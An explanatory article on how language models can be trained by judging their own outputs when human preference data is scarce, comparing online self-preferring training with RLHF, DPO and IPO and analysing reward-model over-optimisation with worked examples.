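# Language models that improve by judging their own outputs when preference data is scarce

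## What counts as improving without external supervision?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The model can then continue text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow requests. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Much of post-training uses human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, and the model learns to write more answers like the ones they chose.

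Human comparisons of model answers are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to let the model do some of the comparing. In self-judging, a model samples several answers, the same model or a frozen earlier copy judges which are better, and the model learns from those judgements. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small model trained this way outperformed the standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), when both had only 2% of the usual human comparisons, and again on subjects that the comparisons did not cover. The paper also says that a second model could improve "without external supervision". How much that phrase means depends on what counts as external, and deciding that requires knowing how training on preferences ordinarily works.

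### From a comparison to a trained model

Take a forum post in which someone describes sharing a flat and asks for advice about leaving it. The post is the prompt, and the task is to summarise it. Two candidate summaries are:

- A: "I'm moving out in March and my flatmate can't pay the rent alone. How do I tell her?"
- B: "I have lived with my flatmate for two years and we get on well."

An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make a preference pair. A typical offline preference dataset contains a few tens of thousands of these pairs, collected before training and fixed from then on.

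The label records which summary won but not by how much. Perhaps nine annotators in ten would have chosen A, perhaps only six. The probability that one answer is preferred to another is the preference strength, and a yes-or-no label hides it. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, offers a way to recover it. The model assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that only the difference between two scores matters:

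P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. The assumption that each answer has one score rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, although groups of people sometimes have such preferences.

RLHF has three stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats as the basic recipe. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the pretrained model learns to imitate example answers and becomes the SFT model. In the second, developers train a separate reward model on preference pairs. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until its scores make the annotators' choices probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. For the pair above, that means raising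 the score of A relative to the score of B.

The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The model in training, called the policy and written π, generates fresh answers to prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm (most often proximal policy optimisation, PPO) shifts probability towards the answers with high scores. The objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

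over answers y that the policy itself generates. Here π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the policy's answers. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and grows as they part, and β sets the price of parting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answer it saw in training, and without a restraint the policy may shrink to a few high-scoring answers. Suppose the reward model has picked up from pairs like the one above that summaries ending in a question win. The policy can then collect reward by ending every summary in a question, so that the training score rises while true quality stalls or falls, which is over-optimisation.

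All this is heavy machinery. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that must sit in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the reward to come. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs only the first two. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution. The best policy makes each answer as likely as the reference model does, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) equals β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that one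 can compute from a preference pair directly:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)] )

Training makes the preferred summary more likely and the rejected one less likely, both measured against the reference model, and has the strongest effect on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The quantity β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] is the implicit reward. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, with β at 0.1, the implied preference for A is still only 53% and the loss is 0.63. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, approaching zero only as the gap grows without limit. Zhai and colleagues object that this rewards increasing certainty about A even where six in ten annotators would have chosen it, which encourages overfitting.

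### Old answers and new ones

DPO in this form is offline because it trains on stored pairs, including pairs of summaries that the current policy might never write. The third stage of RLHF is online because it trains on answers sampled from the current policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the source of the answers (on-policy if the current model wrote them, off-policy if not) from whether the data set is fixed or keeps growing. In preference training, on-policy answers and a growing data set mostly go together, so "online" will mean training on the current policy's own answers. There are also intermediate arrangements, such as sampling a batch of answers from a recent version of the policy, labeling them, training on the batch, and repeating.

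Several studies cited in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) suggest that online training often gives better results, although the paper itself defends offline methods. But the new answers produced during online training have no labels. When the policy moves from summaries A and B to C and D, someone or something has to judge which new one is better, and this continues throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) identifies this frequent judging as the main expense of online methods, in both annotation and computing. Human annotators can't keep up with a process that produces thousands of answers an hour, so RLHF trains a reward model on a set of human labels to judge in their place. Self-judging uses the language model itself as the judge. Both approaches need some information about what people prefer, and the practical question is how many labels are needed to provide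 it.

### Why labels are scarce

The price of preference data varies widely. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per human comparison, dividing a crowdworker bill reported in 2022 as at least $60,000 by the roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples it paid for. The estimate covers only labour and is a poor guide to the cost of expert work. Lambert gives a similar figure of about $1 or more per label, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a lower cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, though the whole effort took fewer than twenty trained annotators about nine months.

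Difficulty explains much of the spread. An annotator can choose between the two flatmate summaries at a glance. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the questions were deliberately hard and the answers long, simply choosing between two answers took annotators an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes. If the subject is medicine or contract law, the annotator must also be a doctor or a lawyer. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, quote $10 to $30 per expert comparison, a rough figure taken from older papers. Labels also do not transfer well between fields. A hospital cannot assume that comparisons of forum summaries will teach a model to summarise patient notes well, and a new field may have no comparisons at all. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large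 Language Models*, raise the longer-term concern that human judgements will carry less information as models approach or pass human ability in a domain.

Labels from a model cost far less. Banerjee and colleagues put a synthetic comparison at one to two cents, including the cost of generating the conversation. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or nearly 100,000 synthetic ones for the helpfulness task. But the judge in their experiments was Qwen-3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and the models they trained on its labels had seven or eight billion. The smaller models were learning from a larger one, which may be an excellent bargain but is still external supervision.

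### Where outside information gets in

Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a process in which a model repeatedly improves without continuous human supervision, and they explicitly allow teacher models, reward models and automatic checkers to take part. Because this definition covers so much, comparing claims requires asking what each system received from outside and when. The table lists eight places to look for outside input and applies them to the work of Zhai and colleagues and to a well-known predecessor, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), in which a model writes answers, scores them itself and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO.

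| Point of entry | Zhai and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters); Mistral-7B | Llama 2 70B |
| Instruction tuning (general practice in following requests) | None for TinyLlama; already present in Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3,200 human-written examples |
| Demonstrations (example answers for the task) | The answers that annotators had preferred | The same 3,200, chosen for their top human ranking |
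| Seed preferences | 1,525 or 1,850 pairs in the 2% runs; no pairs in the Mistral run | 1,630 judging examples, kept only where the scores matched human rankings |
| Judging prompt | Written criteria for a good answer or summary | A five-point scale with a criterion for each point |
| Choice of prompts | Existing human conversations and forum posts | New prompts from Llama 2-Chat 70B, modelled partly on human ones |
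| Choice of checkpoint or settings | Two settings changed for the 2% dialogue run | Claude 2 compared checkpoints on 253 validation examples |
| Evaluator | Scoring models trained on human labels; GPT-4 | GPT-4; the authors |

The judging prompt matters more than it seems to, because it contains somebody's preferences in condensed form. Zhai and colleagues' prompt for judging summaries runs to several paragraphs on coherence, accuracy and coverage. A model that can apply the coverage criterion will pick A over B because B leaves out the move, even if the model has never seen a preference pair. Rafailov and colleagues therefore describe a written rubric as weak human supervision.

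Demonstrations can also carry preference labels. Before the run that Zhai and colleagues describe as free of external supervision, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on 20% of the prompts in the summarisation data, each with its preferred answer. In terms of the example, the model learned to imitate A, and it saw A rather than B because an annotator had chosen A. Although no pair trained the judge, human choices still determined what the model copied, on about ten times as many prompts as the 2% run used.

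The choice of a checkpoint, meaning a saved version of the model from some point in training, is easier to overlook because the training itself uses no labels. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), every reward computed without correct answers eventually led to a collapse in accuracy on the validation problems. The experimenters therefore stopped each run at its peak validation accuracy, which can't be measured without correct answers, and tested that version. A user without those answers would not have known when to stop and might well have ended up with a worse model than the one reported. Evaluation raises a milder form of the same issue. If researchers try several settings and keep the one that GPT-4 rates highest, GPT-4's preferences have helped select the model, whereas scoring a finished model doesn't change it.

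### Three grades of claim

It helps to sort claims of improvement by how much supervision comes from outside. The weakest claim is improvement with few preference labels. Comparisons from people or a stronger model still train the policy or its judge, but there are far fewer of them than usual. The 2% runs used under 2,000 pairs per task, out of about 76,000 for dialogue and 92,000 for summaries. The method of Yuan and colleagues falls into this group, as does that of Lee and colleagues, who use 1% of a large preference data set and let the model infer labels for other text.

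Improvement with no preference labels is a stronger claim. It means that no outside comparisons train the policy or the judge, though demonstrations, prompts, written criteria and the choice of checkpoint may still come from outside. For example, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes a model on labels that the model itself generated for questions from existing data sets. In test-time reinforcement learning, as *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) describes it, the model answers an unlabelled question many times, the most common final answer is treated as correct, and each attempt that matches it earns a reward. This suits arithmetic, where many attempts can arrive at the same number, but not the flatmate post, where hardly any two summaries will be identical. The Mistral run fits this grade only with the reservation about its demonstrations.

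The strictest grade allows none of the outside signals in the table except pretraining, which is exempt because otherwise no language model could qualify. An outside evaluator may measure the result only if nobody uses the measurement to choose a model. Some recent work comes close. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) distinguishes between methods that are given questions and methods that generate their own, such as R-Zero, and *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses neither human-written questions nor supplied correct answers. Whether such a system meets the grade depends on details such as who wrote the instruction that sets the topic and what evidence was used to decide when to stop training. Most published claims of self-improvement belong to the first two grades, including many worded as if they met the third.

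### Two comparisons with RLHF

The claim that self-judging is more robust than RLHF belongs to the first grade and combines two claims, one of which is about scarce preference data. To test that one, both methods should start from the same model, receive the same small set of preference pairs, and be scored by the same evaluator. The more robust method is the one whose quality falls less as the number of labels shrinks. The comparison needs results from both small and full datasets, because a method that beat RLHF by the same margin at 2% and at 100% of the data would be better at both points but no more robust.

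The other claim concerns out-of-domain prompts, which are of a kind absent from the preference data that trained the judge or the reward model. Labels may be plentiful, but they cover other kinds of prompts. Zhai and colleagues trained both the judge and the reward model on general helpful dialogue, then trained policies on questions about baking and academic life with no new labels. "Robust" here means that true quality on the new prompts keeps rising, or at least holds, while the policy is trained to maximize a score learned from other kinds of prompts. Testing this requires an evaluator that is reliable in the new domain and whose judgments were not used in training.

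## How does a model train on its own preferences?

In Zhai and colleagues' online self-preferring (OSP), a frozen copy of the SFT model judges pairs of the policy's answers and estimates a preference strength for each pair. The size of each update depends on that strength, which DPO does not use. Most of OSP's mathematics follows from this difference.

### The judge

Small models are poor judges before any tuning. TinyLlama picked the answer that annotators had preferred in 45% of the dialogue pairs and 52% of the summary pairs, which is about chance. OSP therefore has an optional first stage that turns seed data into judging exercises. Each exercise contains instructions, the prompt, two answers labeled A and B, and the letter of the preferred one. The model learns to produce that letter through ordinary fine-tuning. In the 2% runs, half of the exercises list the preferred answer first and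 half second, so the model can't do well by always choosing A. The stage raised judge accuracy to 57% on dialogue and 62% on summaries. OSP omits it for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which reached 67% on summaries without it.

From then on, the SFT model doesn't change. It serves as both the judge and the reference model, so OSP keeps two models in memory where PPO needs four. The name "self-preferring" is exact only at the first training step, because the policy then changes and the judge doesn't. Freezing the judge gives the policy a fixed target and prevents it from raising its scores by making the judge more lenient. But the judge also doesn't improve. If it overrates summaries that end in a question when training starts, it will still overrate them when training ends, and by then the policy may be writing many more of them. Yuan and colleagues instead use the newly trained model to judge the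 next round, which allows the judge to improve but also lets errors from one round enter the next.

### Which answers to compare

For each prompt, the policy samples K answers, with K set to 7 in most of the experiments. Comparing every pair of 7 answers would take 21 comparisons, so Zhai and colleagues use a shortcut called ranked pairing. The judge first compares each answer with a blank one, and the probability it gives to the real answer becomes that answer's ranking score.

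Suppose seven new summaries of the flatmate post score 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.71. OSP pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and the third with the fifth. It discards the fourth, which has no partner. This takes seven comparisons with the blank answer and three between real answers, ten in all, while comparing every pair of summaries would take 21. For the 21 samples per prompt in one of the Mistral runs, OSP needs 31 comparisons instead of 210.

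The pairs range from lopsided to nearly even, so the policy learns from preferences of varying strength. The blank scores only determine which answers are paired. The judge then compares the two answers in each pair directly, and the update favours the one the judge prefers, even if it has the lower blank score.

A small judge may not be able to tell much from the blank scores, since almost any answer is better than none. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) met a similar problem in *Just Say What You Want*. When they had Mistral-7B grade answers to about 60,000 prompts on a five-point scale, it gave about 80% of them a 4. A token probability can separate answers that would tie on a five-point scale, although the finer differences may be mostly noise. Xu and colleagues dropped the judge. They instruct the model to write one answer that earns ten out of ten and another that earns a lower mark, and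 training treats the first as preferred. The lower mark rises from 3 to 5 to 9 over three rounds, so the answers in each pair become harder to tell apart. Ranked pairing instead mixes easy and hard pairs at every step, and it doesn't rely on the model to write a worse answer on request.

### Reading a preference strength

Suppose two of the new summaries, C and D, form a pair. The judging prompt presents them under the headings A and B and ends just before the letter of the better one. OSP reads the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the next token, without generating any text, and rescales them to add up to one.

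The judge might give C a probability of 0.74 when C is under heading A, but only 0.50 when the order is reversed. A judge without position bias would give the same probability both times. Zhai and colleagues run both orders to reduce this bias, but they don't say how they combine the results. A simple average gives 0.62, which will be the judged strength q in what follows.

### From the strength to a loss

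The derivation starts from an objective that resembles the one for RLHF. In place of a reward, it uses the probability of beating a rival answer y′ drawn from some model μ. For OSP, μ can be the policy itself. Averaged over the rivals, this gives each answer a win rate w(y), and the policy should maximise

average of w(y) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Since w(y) stands where r(x, y) stood before, the solution has the same form, with e^(w/β) in place of e^(r/β). Now define h as the difference between two log-ratios:

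h = log[π(C|x) / π₀(C|x)] − log[π(D|x) / π₀(D|x)]

This gap measures how far training has moved the policy towards C and away from D. For the best policy, βh = w(C) − w(D). Applying σ to both sides turns them into probabilities. The left side, p̂ = σ(βh), is the implicit preference strength, meaning the strength that one can read off the policy's own probabilities. OSP replaces the right side with the judged strength q and trains the policy to bring p̂ close to it. The measure of closeness is cross-entropy:

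loss = −[ q log p̂ + (1 − q) log(1 − p̂) ]

Zhai and colleagues call this the soft-preference cross-entropy loss. In their printed equations, the loss lacks its minus sign, the gradients for OSP and DPO have opposite signs, and β multiplies only one of the two log-ratios. The version here corrects all three errors.

If q is 1, the second term vanishes and the loss becomes the DPO loss. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the DPO loss for an unlimited supply of human labels, which has the same form as the OSP loss but with the true preference strength in place of q. If a hundred annotators compared C with D and 62 chose C, DPO trained on all hundred labels would also settle at 0.62.

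Most data sets contain only one label per pair, and DPO treats that label as if every rater agreed. Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair with a true preference strength of 0.8 and only a few labels, all of which happen to favor the same answer. The optimal DPO policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however large β is. They suggest that RLHF suffers less from this in practice because its reward model never quite fits such extreme labels. OSP instead uses the judge's estimate in place of the missing votes, so its success depends on how well the judge's probabilities match how often it is right. Zhai and colleagues report how often the judge is right, but not whether it is right 62% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.62.

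### Where training stops

Azar and colleagues proposed a different remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which keeps yes-or-no labels but aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss for a pair in which C won as (βh − ½)², which is lowest at h = 1/(2β) and rises beyond that point.

All three losses change the policy in the same direction for a pair that C wins. Each update is proportional to

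β · weight · ( ∇ log π(C|x) − ∇ log π(D|x) )

where ∇ log π(C|x) is the change in the model's parameters that raises the probability of C fastest. A positive weight makes C more likely relative to D, and a negative weight does the reverse. Only the weight differs between the methods.

Suppose the judged strength is 0.62, β is 0.1, and training has brought the log-ratio of C to +2 and that of D to −1. The gap h is then 3, and the implicit strength is σ(0.3) = 0.574.

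| Loss | Weight | Weight at h = 3 | Gap at which updates stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSP | q − p̂ | 0.62 − 0.574 = 0.046 | log[q / (1 − q)] / β = 4.9 |
| DPO | 1 − p̂ | 1 − 0.574 = 0.426 | None |
| IPO | 1 − 2βh | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 / (2β) = 5 |

At this point, DPO widens the gap between the two answers about nine times as strongly as OSP, and it continues to widen it after OSP has stopped. If other updates raised the gap to 8, the implicit strength would be 0.69. OSP and IPO would then narrow the gap, while DPO would still widen it. The size of IPO's weight depends on how the loss is scaled, so its stopping point is the better basis for comparison.

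OSP and IPO stop at almost the same place here only because of the number chosen for the example. IPO's target is a gap of 5 for every pair, which corresponds to an implicit strength of 0.622. OSP would stop at a gap of 2 for a judged strength of 0.55 and at 29 for a strength of 0.95. When training begins and p̂ is still 0.5, a pair with a nearly even judged strength of 0.53 has a weight of 0.03 under OSP and 0.5 under DPO. This difference matters a great deal when the judge is right only 57% of the time, because DPO gives uncertain judgments the same weight as confident ones. Both methods give a confident mistake nearly full weight.

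Azar and colleagues checked their account of DPO on toy problems with three or four possible answers and no language model. When one of three answers beat both others in the data, DPO eventually gave it all the probability at every value of β, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. This confirms the mathematics, but it cannot show how often training a real language model for one pass over its data goes far enough for the difference to matter.

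Zhai and colleagues' settings raise the same doubt about OSP. They set β to 0.02 for summaries and for the 2% dialogue run, and to 0.001 for dialogue with the full data. If β multiplies both log-ratios, as the derivation requires, a judged strength of 0.62 means stopping at a gap of 24 when β is 0.02 and 490 when it is 0.001. At 0.001, even a gap of 50 raises the implicit strength only to 0.512, so the stopping rule would hardly ever take effect. OSP would still give firm verdicts more weight than weak ones, and any benefit in the full-data run probably came from that weighting.

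### A gap in the derivation

Replacing the right side with q does not follow from the derivation, which gives the target as σ(w(C) − w(D)). Both win rates lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1, and the target can't exceed σ(1) = 0.731. The judge's token probability can. A verdict of 0.95 requires βh = 2.9, nearly three times the largest value that the stated objective permits. Zhai and colleagues justify the replacement on practical grounds, since nobody can compute the exact win rate of an answer against everything that a model might write. The replacement is therefore a heuristic, which leaves the question of what it optimises.

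Using the judge's log-odds, log[q / (1 − q)], in place of the difference in win rates does little harm when all the answers are close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small difference in score changes a win rate by about a quarter as much, because the slope of σ at zero is ¼. A judged strength of 0.62 implies a difference in score of 0.49 and a difference in win rate of about 0.12, so the stated objective would stop at a gap of 1.2, while OSP stops at 4.9. This is roughly the same as dividing β by four, and anyone tuning β by experiment would correct for it without noticing. The two targets differ more on one-sided pairs, because the log-odds keep growing as the win rates approach their limits. When the judge is almost certain, OSP behaves like DPO and loses most of its protection against overfitting.

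In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) use the same cross-entropy loss with a target computed from the difference in win rates, and they discuss the ceiling. Multiplying the win rates and β by the same constant spreads the targets out without changing the best policy. For example, a difference of 0.5 gives a target of 0.62, or 0.95 after multiplication by six. But a larger constant weakens their guarantee of how accurately a given amount of data will train the policy, so they keep the constant moderate and train only on pairs with a clear winner.

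The policy that OSP trains also can't reproduce circular preferences, although its judge can express them. Zhai and colleagues note that the judge compares answers directly and so does not depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption. But the policy's implicit preference strength comes from one number per answer, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the judge prefers C to D, D to E and E to C, each with a strength of 0.7, the three gaps between the policy's numbers must still add up to zero, and the best fit sets all of them to zero. The policy then treats the three answers as equal.

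If the judge's verdicts fit the Bradley-Terry model, the policy that matches them is the one that RLHF would produce from the corresponding rewards. This follows from the equivalence between DPO and RLHF that Azar and colleagues prove. OSP then effectively pursues the RLHF objective with the frozen judge in place of the reward model. Any advantage over RLHF would have to come from a better judge or easier optimisation. Zhai and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the advantage comes from avoiding rewards.

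Online IPO, as described in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), is closer to the stated objective. It trains the policy's gap to match the difference in win rates divided by β. The paper proves that replacing each win rate with a single yes-or-no comparison against a third sampled answer leaves the average training gradient unchanged. OSP could use this method by comparing its seven answers with one another, which would take 21 comparisons per prompt instead of ten.

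### Which parts of OSP matter

Zhai and colleagues tested the effects of the loss, the pairing and the source of the answers by changing one at a time. They ran all these ablations on TinyLlama with 2% of the dialogue data and rated the results with SteamSHP, a scoring model trained on human preferences. The paper shows the results as training curves and describes their order in words, so they are better evidence of how the variants rank than of how much they differ.

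With the DPO loss, scores improved a little at first and then fell as the loss went on decreasing. IPO did better, and the soft loss did better still. The comparison with IPO is more informative than the one with DPO because IPO also has a stopping point, which can be enough on its own to beat DPO. Since IPO aims for the same gap on every pair, the further gain suggests that using different strengths for different pairs helps. The evidence would be stronger if the methods had been tuned equally. Zhai and colleagues raised β and K for OSP in this setting after finding that the judge discriminated weakly between answers. They list β for offline DPO and IPO but do not say whether the online versions kept it. They also did not try shuffling the judged strengths among the pairs, which would show directly whether those strengths are informative.

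DPO's failure here does not show that online DPO fails in general. Guo, Zhang and colleagues had already applied DPO to a policy's fresh answers in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), but they used a separate, stronger language model to choose the winner. Rosset and colleagues also use the DPO loss in the practical version of their algorithm. GPT-4-Turbo labels their pairs, and they discard those without a clear margin. When they tested this filter on stored data, training on the clearest 42,000 of 63,000 pairs raised the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 9.6% to 11.6%. A yes-or-no label loses little information when the judge is good and one answer is clearly better. OSP has a weak judge and keeps the close pairs, where knowing the strength of a preference can help most.

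Training on random pairs also worked under the soft loss, though less well and less steadily than training on ranked pairs. Fine-tuning on only the highest-rated answer (RAFT) levelled off at a lower score, presumably because the model learns nothing from the worse answers. SPIN, which always treats the answer in the data set as the winner and the model's own as the loser, failed because the SFT model already wrote better answers than those in the data set. Rosset and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with much stronger winning answers. When they treated every GPT-4-Turbo answer as better than those of their 7-billion-parameter model, the trained model reached a win rate of 16%, against 25% for their own method, in which the judge chose the winner.

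### Why fresh answers help

The last ablation varied the source of the answers. Sampling from the current policy beat both sampling from the SFT model and RSO, a method that filters the SFT model's samples to imitate those of an ideal policy. Zhai and colleagues suggest that sampling from the current policy explores more widely and so covers more of what it might write.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) gives a reason to doubt that explanation. Its experiments also showed a clear advantage for online training, but neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain it alone. Offline training made policies better at telling which of two answers was preferred and worse at writing good ones. Online training had the opposite effect. Judging by prompt is a different skill from the one measured there,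 but if the same pattern holds, a policy partway through online training would be a worse judge than a frozen earlier version of itself, and OSP would be right not to update its judge.

Rosset and colleagues' theory suggests how fresh answers could help even when the stored ones are good. Their bound on a trained policy's error depends on how far the policy is from its target on answers that the two would actually write, divided by the same distance on the answers in the training pairs. A policy can fit stored pairs closely and still be wrong about its own answers if few of the pairs resemble them. Sampling from the current policy keeps the training answers similar to the ones it would write.

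In one set of experiments, three rounds of online training with newly sampled answers gave a win rate of 25.0% against GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 18.2% for four passes of offline DPO. Some of that difference came from longer answers, and after a correction for length the figures were 22.6% and 19.5%. The online runs also used new labels from GPT-4-Turbo, so the remaining difference may not be due to the new answers alone.

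A further run came closer to isolating the effect of training a model on its own current outputs. Rosset and colleagues collected the pairs from all three rounds, shuffled them, and trained the original model on the whole set at once. The pairs were the same, but most no longer came from the model being trained. The win rate fell to 18.3%, or 18.6% after the length correction, no better than offline DPO. The shuffled run also left out the updates to the reference model between rounds, which may explain part of the fall. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that GPT-4 marks out of ten, the model from the shuffled run did slightly better than the one trained round by round, scoring 7.70 against 7.48. Rosset and colleagues put more trust in the win rates, which are based on 805 prompts.

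## Why does RLHF weaken when preference labels are scarce?

When preference labels are scarce, the reward model in RLHF learns less and makes its worst mistakes on answers unlike those in its training data. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce more of those answers.

### From few labels to a bad policy

A reward model can be made from a copy of the SFT model by adding a final layer with random weights. The reward model's first scores are therefore meaningless, even though the layers below the new one already represent a great deal about text. During training, gradients pass back through the random layer into those lower layers. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, argue that this can distort the representations learned in pretraining.

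Freezing the lower layers prevents the distortion but keeps the reward model from adapting enough. In experiments with the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, a reward model with frozen layers had a judge accuracy of 63.9% after training on 40,000 preference pairs and 63.8% after 400,000. When the lower layers were trained too, accuracy was 68.8% with the smaller set and 72.1% with the larger one. The lower layers therefore have to change, but a small data set provides little information about how. OSP's judge avoids this problem because it uses the probabilities of "A" and "B" from an output layer already trained during pretraining.

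A small data set also contains more misleading coincidences. Among 1,800 pairs of summaries, the winners may happen to end in a question more often than the losers, with too few counterexamples to keep the reward model from learning to favor questions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example that if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. It will then score ordinary answers roughly correctly but greatly overrate a summary that is longer than the post.

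Reinforcement learning finds such answers because it looks for high scores, and an answer can score highly by being good or by being overrated. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in quality is then

gain in score × Var(quality) / [ Var(quality) + Var(noise) ]

If quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real, but this drops to a tenth if the noise has nine times the variance of quality. In both cases, quality still rises whenever the score does. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the answers move away from the labelled ones, and Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason for the falls they observed.

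### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a six-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers kept 10,000 pairs for validation and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They could then optimise against a small reward model and check the gold reward at every stage.

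They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both move the answers away from those of the initial policy, and d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so even 1,000 samples per prompt give only 5.9. The gold reward, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

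best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors counteract that improvement. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest gold reward, 1.25, at d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5. Doubling β halves both the peak reward and the d at which it occurs. The score from the small reward model keeps rising past the peak, so the training record doesn't show where the peak is.

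Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000. They also found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold reward at a given distance from it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### How much data a reward model needs

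More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance on the validation data, and optimising against them produced little improvement. Training for four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. Larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to do noticeably better than chance. That result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, where the authors worked, and they say it may be specific to their setup.

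Both of Zhai and colleagues' 2% data sets fall just short of that threshold. The 2,000 figure must depend on the task, the pretrained model and the consistency of the labels, but it is a reason to expect RLHF to struggle with that little data even if its reinforcement learning stage has no flaw.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the effect of data size with openly available models. Under best-of-n, they saw clear over-optimisation only after reversing a quarter of the labels to imitate annotator disagreement. Methods without a separate reward model follow a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and its relatives, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. It reports that the formula has half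 the error of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove for an idealised model that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of quality among possible answers and p is the share of them that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, and the best of m random draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Moving the policy further than the labels can support brings no further gain, so K should grow only with the logarithm of M.

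When K is not the limit, cutting 90,000 comparisons to 1,800 lowers the formula's ceiling by only 18% if p is 1 and 31% if p is 0.01. But a real reward model can fall well short of this ceiling, which assumes the best possible use of the labels and levels off where Gao and colleagues' measured curves turn down.

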